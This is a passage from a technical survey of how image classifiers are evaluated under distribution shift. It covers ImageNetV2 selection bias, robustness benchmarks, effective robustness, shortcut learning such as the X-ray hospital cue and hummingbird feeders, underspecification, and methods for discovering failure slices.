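Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = u · Φ⁻¹(acc_orig) + v

Here u depends on how widely difficulty varies in each set, and v depends mainly on the difference in average difficulty. Setting u = 1 and v = −0.36 roughly reproduces the ImageNetV2 results. An accuracy of 80% then becomes 68.5%, and 90% becomes 82.2%. The better classifier loses less accuracy, even though the new images differ only in being harder. A slope above 1 therefore doesn't rule out a little overfitting.

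The difficulty of the images depended heavily on how the team chose them. From the same pool of candidates, the team also built a test set using only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. With the ten most-selected images in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original, compared with 11.8 points lower on ImageNetV2. All of these images passed the same manual check for wrong labels, but the choice among them changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks tested that came after AlexNet.

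### How much of the drop is a selection effect?

Matching the selection frequencies should have made ImageNetV2 about as hard as the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that it did not, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is. Suppose that a validation image and a new Flickr picture both have a measured frequency of 70%. Most Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, so the new picture's true frequency is probably lower than 70%. The validation image had already passed a quality filter, so its true frequency is probably higher. Matching on measured frequency therefore tends to select new images that are harder to recognise than the originals.

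Engstrom's team measured the images again, with 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the measurements used to build ImageNetV2, the new images had scored slightly higher than the originals, 73% to 71%. Noisier measurements also increased the drop in accuracy, as the theory predicts. The drop grew from 12 to 14 points when the team repeated the matching with five workers' answers per image instead of ten.

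To estimate how much of the drop this bias explains, the team reweighted the ImageNetV2 images to match the original frequencies. Reweighting with the new measurements as they were cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because even measurements from 40 workers contain some noise, the team also corrected for it. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

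Most of the drop therefore seems to come from images that are harder to recognise. The remaining 3.6 points could reflect overfitting or some other difference between the sets, and the method can't show which. Whatever the cause, ResNet-152 still gets a third of the ImageNetV2 images wrong. In a human comparison by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, people did about equally well on both sets.

### Test sets with larger changes

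Other test sets change the images much more, and the table lists the most widely used ones. The sizes of ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch come from *MINT* (2025), a study of adapting image-text models to new data.

| Test set | What changes | How its builders made it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs | repeated ImageNet's procedure | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes |
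| ImageNet-C | noise, blur, weather effects, digital artefacts | altered the validation images with software | every validation image, in many versions |
| ImageNet-R | art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | collected renditions of ImageNet classes | 30,000 images, 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white drawings | collected about 50 sketches per class | about 50,000 images, 1,000 classes |
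| ImageNet-A | difficult photographs | kept web images that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 7,500 images, 200 classes |
| ObjectNet | unusual angles and settings | had people photograph household objects at home | 113 classes shared with ImageNet |

ImageNet-C is a synthetic test, because software alters existing pictures. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who introduced it in 2019, used 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions do far more damage than others, so they measured each classifier's errors relative to AlexNet's. If E_{s,c}(f) is the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

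CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

where both sums run over the five severities. Suppose a classifier's error rates on fog are 30%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%, which sum to 230, while AlexNet's sum to 395. The corruption error for fog is then 230/395, or 58%. The mean corruption error averages this ratio over the 15 corruptions, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. A classifier can improve its score without becoming any less sensitive to fog, simply by making fewer mistakes on every kind of image.

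The way a test set was built can also limit its meaning. ImageNet-A is hard for ResNet-50 by construction. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5%. Above ResNet-50's level, each additional point on ImageNet goes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Collecting one network's failures thus produced a set that somewhat better networks quickly learned to handle. (Wrong labels add to the measured error on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, as described above.)

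ObjectNet's builders reported a very large drop in accuracy. Ali Borji disputed how they had measured it, partly because many of the pictures show several objects, but Taori and colleagues note that Borji still found a substantial drop after allowing for problems with the labels. A fair comparison also requires the same classes in both datasets, so Taori's team compared accuracy on ObjectNet with accuracy on ImageNet images from only the 113 shared classes.

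Newer convolutional networks do better on these sets, but the gains vary widely. On ImageNet-R, the best network that Taori's team tested without extra training data scored 57.8% in 2020. In the DINOv3 tests five years later, a conventionally trained ConvNeXt scored 58.4%, and one trained to imitate a transformer scored 81.3%. Progress on ImageNetV2 has been steadier. ResNet-152 lost 11.3 points there, and EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million additional images, lost 7.5. *ConceptScope* (2025) compared 34 networks trained on ImageNet, including VGGs, ResNets and transformers. A ConvNeXt had the highest average accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. It also led on the hardest group of images, which were grouped by the visual concepts they contain.

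### Separating robustness from accuracy

A network that gains five points on ImageNet will usually gain on ImageNetV2 as well, so a higher score on shifted images isn't enough to show that a training method makes networks more robust. Taori and colleagues proposed to measure what remains after taking this into account. Let acc₁ be a classifier's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. Effective robustness is

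ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. To estimate it, the team rescaled both accuracies with the logit function, log(p / (1 − p)), which behaves much like the probit, and fitted a straight line to 78 networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way. An ordinary network has ρ close to zero. EfficientNet-L2 has a ρ of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, because the line predicts a loss of 8.6 points and the network loses 7.5.

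The study covered 204 models and 213 test conditions. Of the models, 86 were specifically trained or designed to be robust, but few of these had much effective robustness on photographs from new sources such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

A network can also have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on new images. Taori's team tested networks on short video clips, counting a network as wrong if it misclassified any of about 20 nearly identical frames. Networks trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness (ρ) of 6.7 points on one of the two video sets, so their answers changed less from frame to frame than their accuracy would suggest. But this training also lowered their accuracy, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 8.5 points lower on this test, on average, than a ResNet-50 trained normally. The team calls this comparison with the normally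 trained network relative robustness. A useful method has to improve both effective and relative robustness.

Software can produce synthetic tests in any quantity, but Taori and colleagues found that they poorly predicted robustness on real photographs. Across the special and extra-data models, the correlation between robustness on synthetic tests and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. The corruption result accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models. Some corruptions, including changes in brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted better than the average, but training on them did not produce substantial effective robustness on photographs from new sources.

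Renditions are an exception. DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures using other neural networks, gave a ρ of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R when combined with another augmentation method. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points in absolute accuracy. So synthetic changes in training can help with some natural shifts. Such training can still be narrow. For example, rotating the training pictures by up to 10 degrees may not prepare a network for larger rotations (Modas, 2022, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*).

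### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness depends on ordinary networks falling on a predictable line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how common such lines are, using more than 3,000 trained models and several pairs of datasets. Theory gives little reason to expect them. The usual guarantee has the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where d measures the distance between the two distributions. If d is 0.3, a classifier with 90% accuracy on D could score anything from 60% to 100% on D′, and two classifiers with equal accuracy on D could differ widely on D′.

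In practice they often differ very little. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for after the probit transform. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of very small images in ten classes.

| Standard test | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
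| CIFAR-10 | the same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | later images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks fell on the line, and so did much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar training pictures. Miller and colleagues also varied the size of the networks, stopped training early, and used as little as 1% of the training images. These changes moved models along the line but not off it. Where such a line exists, a tester can estimate a new network's accuracy on the shifted images from its ordinary accuracy. But someone first has to label enough shifted images to find the line, and the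 line applies only to that shift.

The Camelyon17 dataset consists of microscope images of breast-cancer tissue, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour. The test images come from a hospital that contributed no training images and whose staining and imaging differ. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each network's results over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Ordinary test accuracy would therefore be almost no help to a hospital choosing between two such classifiers.

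Higher accuracy on familiar images can even go with lower accuracy on new ones. This can happen when most training pictures of one class share a background that goes with a different class in the new images. The more a classifier relies on the background, the better it does on familiar images and the worse it does on new ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution). They took ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

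The team then trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the trade-off clearly. The pattern vanished when the researchers put all ten networks on one chart and plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes. Earlier surveys may have missed it because they mostly compared finished networks of different designs, which often behave alike. Teney's team found reversals to varying degrees in four of five other datasets, one of which contains text rather than images.

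Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make the correlation negative. They proved a lower bound on the error under shift for a linear classifier, which is far simpler than a convolutional network.

The linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNetV2 still holds across hundreds of models. But the shift between those datasets is mild, and Teney and colleagues argue that reversals appear when shifts are more severe. Developers usually choose when to stop training, and which version to keep, by accuracy on familiar images. If the relationship is reversed for the images a classifier will be used on, they will pass over the version that works best on them.

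### Do larger networks or more data help?

Making an ordinary network larger usually makes it more accurate, which moves it up the line. The loss under shift shrinks, but effective robustness stays near zero. Design changes can have the same effect. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built a version of ConvNeXt whose internal features rotate predictably when the picture turns by 90 degrees. Trained from scratch on small datasets, it beat the standard ConvNeXt by 15.2 points on pet breeds, 2.7 on scenes and 1.8 on tissue patches. On related datasets from other sources, its leads were 15.3, 1.5 and 2.3 points, so there is little sign that the design helped under shift beyond its general gain in accuracy. With pre-training on ImageNet, the modified network was 2.8 points behind the standard one on average across nine datasets.

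Taori and colleagues found that only training on more data produced effective robustness on several natural shifts, though the gains on ImageNetV2 were small and irregular. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images gained nothing (−0.2). When the team trained on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. The quantity of data therefore seems to matter less than its variety, although the fractions were all smaller than ImageNet and the result might differ for much larger datasets.

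CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images and had far more effective robustness than earlier models. The size of the training set, the use of language, the training objective, or the images themselves could have explained the difference. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these explanations separately and ruled out the first three as the main cause. Replacing ImageNet pictures with a broader collection of Flickr photographs did change robustness substantially. Changing the training images requires neither a transformer nor captions, so convolutional classifiers may benefit too.

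A network may lose this robustness when its developers fine-tune it for a particular task, as *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports. Teney and colleagues describe an earlier result that may partly explain this: pre-trained models are above the line early in fine-tuning but return to it by the end. A developer who starts from a robust network therefore needs to test it again after fine-tuning.

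### When the training data already contain the shift

Some of these gains may come from training on web data that already includes sketches and other kinds of images that would be new to a network trained on ImageNet photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by training CLIP models on different selections from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. A model trained only on natural images kept its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but had much less on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than a model trained on an unfiltered selection. Much of CLIP's success with renditions therefore came from having renditions in its training data.

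The test images themselves can also appear in the training set, which is a separate problem. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's robustness on natural shifts did not carry over to the benchmark's other tests, and raised overlap with the training data as a possible explanation. It proposed removing test images that match or closely resemble training images, but could check only a small part of CLIP's training data. The old test sets are still in use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet-Sketch to represent a strong shift in style. The score is a fair measure of how well a model handles sketches, but weak evidence of how it will handle kinds of images that were not in its training data.

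In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with ImageNet-C, because blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web. They designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another redraws it in bent vertical strips, and another covers it with small patches cut from unrelated images. Each distortion comes in five strengths. To make comparison with people practical, the test has only 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", so guessing would score about 6%. Nineteen volunteers classified distorted pictures in a laboratory, viewing each for 2.5 seconds.

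| Classifier | Type | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | convolutional | ImageNet-1k | 77.3% | 20.0% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | convolutional | ImageNet-1k | 82.3% | 33.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 2 billion from the web, then ImageNet | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | convolutional | 2 billion from the web, then ImageNet-1k | 88.6% | 54.8% |
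| EVA-G | transformer | 30 million, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| Average person | | | | 47.0% |
| Best person | | | | 55.2% |

ImageNet accuracy predicts these results poorly. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 differ by about one point on ImageNet but by 13 points on LAION-C, where DenseNet-161 matches ResNet-50 even though it scores four points lower on ImageNet. Both ConvNeXts were pretrained on the same web collection, and the larger one scores 12.5 points higher, which suggests that size helps with unfamiliar distortions. However, their later training on ImageNet also differed, so the gap may not be due to size alone.

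The largest ConvNeXt matches the best volunteer overall. It is more accurate when the distortion lightens and darkens alternate squares (77.4% against 63.4%) and less accurate when patches cover the picture (20.8% against 35.7%). Some of the transformers do beat people on the patches, probably by using whatever background is still visible, so high accuracy on such images may not mean that a classifier can recognise a mostly hidden object in an unfamiliar place.

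Li and colleagues also checked that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify. They fine-tuned a transformer on more than 336,000 training images with the same six distortions, and its accuracy on the bent strips rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. But a developer could easily raise a classifier's score in the same way, and a high score would then no longer show how the classifier copes with new distortions.

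## What do classifiers get wrong, and how are failures found?

Accuracy measures how often a classifier is right, but not which images it gets wrong or why. Many mistakes happen because the classifier relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training images but not elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this shortcut learning and argue that it underlies many of deep learning's problems. An ordinary test set rarely exposes a shortcut, because its images come from the same source as the training images, so the cue works on them too.

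### The X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

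A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The labels, which came from radiologists' reports, marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so the hospital was a strong clue. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

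When the team scored the hospitals separately, the pneumonia network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on NIH's. Much of the combined AUC of 0.931 therefore came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's, which doesn't help a doctor at either hospital.

To test this explanation, the team built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at each hospital. With 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A stronger shortcut thus produced a better test result and, apparently, a worse classifier. (The fall is less certain than the rise, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.)

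Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. One network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error on 6,254 images. The two groups had different rates of pneumonia, so a classifier could use the department to help predict the disease.

### Texture, shape and local detail

Shortcuts in photographs are harder to identify. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software to repaint one object in the texture of another, producing 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, the shape bias is

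n_s / (n_s + n_t)

and answers that match neither do not count. People's shape bias was 95.9%, while ResNet-50's was 22.1% and VGG-16's 17.2%. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%. This network withstood most image distortions better than the ordinary one, although its top-1 accuracy on normal ImageNet images fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on ImageNet brought accuracy back to 76.7%.

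Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The borrowed textures carried colours and pieces of outline with them, and they covered the background as well as the object, so more of the image supported the texture answer. People also answered by clicking silhouette-like icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert's team avoided the conflict by weakening one cue at a time. They disrupted overall shape by dividing each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

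| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

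Filtering out texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, while shuffling images to disrupt local shape reduced it by nearly three quarters. Modern training removed much of that weakness without changing the architecture. But that training often includes images with missing patches, which somewhat resemble shuffled images, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test. Shuffling also creates false edges, and filtering leaves some texture. The important cue depends on the task too, since ResNet-50s trained on satellite images relied more on texture and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

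Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found a further problem with the original measure. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, their answers matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most matched neither. Kim's team tested shape and texture on separate images and scored each cue by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among the network's guesses. On this test, texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The new figure depends on the choice of classes, because the team tested shape on ten classes and texture on ten others.

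Little evidence therefore remains that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for texture. The evidence that older networks depend on small-scale detail much more than people do is stronger, because it doesn't rely on tests that force a choice between two cues.

### Backgrounds and bird feeders

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much classifiers rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect". An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% when the new background came from another picture of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Only the 6.0-point drop between same-class and random-class backgrounds measures reliance on the background's class. The larger drop from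 the original pictures to same-class backgrounds comes mostly from the cutting and pasting, which is why the team used same-class backgrounds for comparison.

The same architecture trained on only the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points, and the team could not explain the difference. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, reached 40–50% accuracy on normal pictures, compared with 11% for random guessing. Deliberately chosen backgrounds caused the most errors. For 87.5% of the objects, the team found a background that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's.

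Using the background isn't always a fault, since people use context too. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues therefore looked for cues that are enough to trigger a class when the object itself is absent. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) describes how they split the logit of class k into separate contributions:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

Each α_l is the contribution of one pattern of internal features that varies across the training pictures of that class. For "hummingbird", one pattern corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of that class's training pictures. The software picked ten patterns per class and, for each one, showed a reviewer the training pictures with the largest α_l and a synthetic image generated to increase α_l. After a second person checked the reviewer's choices, 322 harmful cues remained, in 233 of the 1,000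 classes.

The team then searched for real photographs that contained the cue without the object. Several classifiers, including a ConvNeXt, labelled empty bird feeders as hummingbirds and graffiti as freight cars. They also labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. ImageNet's test images would hardly reveal these errors, because feeders in them nearly always appear with a hummingbird.

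The team built a test set from these photographs, with 75 images for each of 100 cues. It measures how well a classifier's score for a class separates real examples from cue-only images, again as an AUC. A large ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet-1k scored 0.803, and one pre-trained on the full ImageNet scored 0.910. The full collection has a class for bird feeders, so the second network's pre-training included distinguishing them from hummingbirds. These scores exaggerate the danger in everyday use, because the team kept only images that had fooled at least two of four classifiers.

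Subtracting the positive contributions of the known cues from the logit is a cheap repair:

f_k(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0)

where the sum covers only the harmful patterns. It raised the first ConvNeXt's score from 0.803 to 0.819 and left its ImageNet accuracy at 84.8%, so most of the reliance remained.

An earlier project used a looser definition and found more cues. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) describes a method in which people judge whether an internal feature responds to the object or to something else. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the method to five features for every ImageNet class and found 630 spurious features across 357 classes. A check on more images confirmed what the feature responded to in 547 of the 630 cases, but it did not show that these cues cause errors. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automated the search for spurious cues in a vision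 transformer, and its examples are again freight cars and hummingbirds.

### Equal accuracy, different failures

Two networks trained in the same way on the same images often fail in different ways, so biased training data does not fully explain their failures. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if the same training images can produce many classifiers that have about the same test accuracy but behave differently on other data.

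One study trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Their mean accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a network's ordinary accuracy did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. More training data did not remove the larger spread on altered images. Among 30 larger networks pre-trained on 300 million images, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ImageNet and 1.9 points on low-contrast images.

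Classifiers with similar overall accuracy may make different mistakes. On ObjectNet, the set of household objects at unusual angles, the ResNet-50s' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, but pairs of these networks gave different answers on an average of 51% of the images. On ImageNet images of the same classes, the average was 24.5%. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the networks were only about 26% accurate on ObjectNet and each image has many possible wrong labels.

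D'Amour's team found similar variation in medical classifiers. Ten versions of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The accuracy of a skin-condition classifier also varied between versions for some skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of that variation. A developer who retrains a classifier therefore has to repeat the tests on unusual images, even if accuracy on the standard test has not changed.

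### What an average hides

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If a share p_g of the images belongs to group g, and the classifier's accuracy on that group is a_g, then

overall accuracy = Σ_g p_g · a_g

Suppose that 95% of a clinic's pictures come from its usual camera and 5% from an older one:

| | Usual camera (95%) | Older camera (5%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 96% | 58% | 94.1% |
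| Classifier B | 95% | 77% | 94.1% |

The overall figures are identical, but A makes nearly twice as many mistakes on the older camera. A single bad class is even easier to miss. If a classifier got every image of one ImageNet class wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, well inside the sampling margin.

Reporting accuracy for each class and subgroup is the obvious remedy, but results for small groups are noisy. Suppose a classifier had a true accuracy of 80% on each of 1,000 classes. With 50 test images per class, chance alone would probably give the lowest-scoring class a score of about 60%. A tester therefore needs new images of that class to confirm that the classifier is worse at it. Subgroup testing also requires someone to think of the group in advance and record which images belong to it, and few testers would record which images contain a bird feeder.

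### Searching for error-prone groups

Slice discovery algorithms search for groups of images on which a classifier does unusually badly, without anyone specifying the groups in advance. A slice is a set of images with something in common, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one whose average loss (the penalty for wrong answers) exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold. The search needs images that the classifier was not trained on, because a large network makes few mistakes on its training images.

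*Domino* (2022) introduced a widely used algorithm for finding groups of images on which a classifier does worse. It uses an image-text model to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. It then groups images that are alike in content, correct label and the classifier's prediction, and finds phrases that match each group. The algorithm needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on commercial systems whose weights are secret. It has more difficulty finding a group when the classifier is only slightly worse on it than elsewhere.

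*CASPER* (2026) describes a later method, LADDER, that uses the classifier's internal features. LADDER computes the average difference in these features between correctly and incorrectly classified images of a class, retrieves sentences that match this difference, and uses a language model to suggest what the classifier may be relying on.

Methods for finding a classifier's weaknesses are hard to check on real classifiers, because nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses they should find. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used synthetic images to train networks with known weaknesses. The methods' success at finding these weaknesses depended on how many a network had and which features defined them.

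Even a correctly found group can mislead the person who reads it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people groups of images on which a network had failed to detect an object. Some groups came from Domino or from PlaneSpot, a similar algorithm, and others were random samples of errors. The participants wrote 180 hypotheses, each describing a kind of picture on which they thought the network did badly. The researchers then collected up to 40 pictures matching each description and measured

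gap = accuracy on the whole class − accuracy on the matching pictures

A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap exceeded a threshold, such as 20 percentage points. People using the algorithms formed correct hypotheses more often than those shown random errors, but many hypotheses were still wrong. Different people often described the same group differently.

The number of pictures in a group that fitted the description did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct, because the group leaves out the pictures the network classified correctly. Suppose an algorithm returns 20 missed stop signs, all in snow. If the dataset contains 400 stop signs in snow and the network found the other 380, its error rate in snow is only 5%. Wrong labels can also mislead the search, since a cluster of mislabelled pictures looks like a cluster of errors.

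### Letting a model propose the failures

Newer systems use language and vision-language models to suggest possible failures and then test them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA examines the images that score highest for a class and proposes an attribute they may share. It then generates or edits images to change that attribute, such as the colour of a suit, and measures how the score changes.

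After reaching a conclusion, the agent generates new pictures of the object with and without the attribute. If the scores do not differ as expected, it revises the conclusion and starts again, usually stopping after two to four rounds. On 130 test models with 18 types of built-in dependence, the agent did better with this check than without it. It also found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

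The dependences built into the test models were simpler than those in an ordinary network, because each model only lowered an object detector's score when a chosen attribute was missing. A change in score is not necessarily an error, since a classifier may give teachers a lower score outside a classroom and still label them all correctly. Generated pictures may also differ from photographs in ways that affect the classifier.

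Two other systems start from existing images. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose groups on which an object detector may fail, and a vision-language model to check the proposals against regions of the images. *SPELUNKA* (2026) generates a caption for every image, extracts the things mentioned, and looks for spurious links that vision-language models make between those things and a target class. It doesn't need a list of suspected cues, but it can't find a cue that the captions leave out, such as a scanner's faint noise pattern.

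### Tests that need no labels

A metamorphic test checks whether a classifier's answers to related inputs agree, so nobody has to label the images. If T is a change that should not affect the answer, such as a slight brightening, the test is

f(T(x)) = f(x)

Any disagreement means that at least one of the two answers is wrong, provided that T really leaves the correct label unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues include such comparisons among their recommended tests, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes their use on networks for self-driving cars. The method misses any error that the change does not disturb. A classifier that calls an empty bird feeder a hummingbird at every brightness passes. (Adversarial examples are also altered images, but they need separate treatment.)

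*DeepXplore* (2017) compared several networks on the same input instead, and searched for images on which they disagreed. It also proposed a measure of how thoroughly a set of images tests a network. Software testers often measure what share of a program's code their tests run, but nearly every image runs the same code in a neural network. DeepXplore counts neurons instead. For a test set T and a threshold t,

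neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one image in T) / (all neurons)

On three small networks for reading handwritten digits, the standard 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

High coverage can be much easier to reach than those figures suggest. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's neurons, and reports faulty behaviour that tests with full coverage had missed. A finer measure in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) divides each neuron's normal range of outputs into k intervals and counts how many the test images reach.

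All these measures mostly consider neurons one at a time, but a network's output depends on their combination. If one image activates only neuron A and another activates only neuron B, coverage of the two neurons is 100%, even though no test has activated them together.

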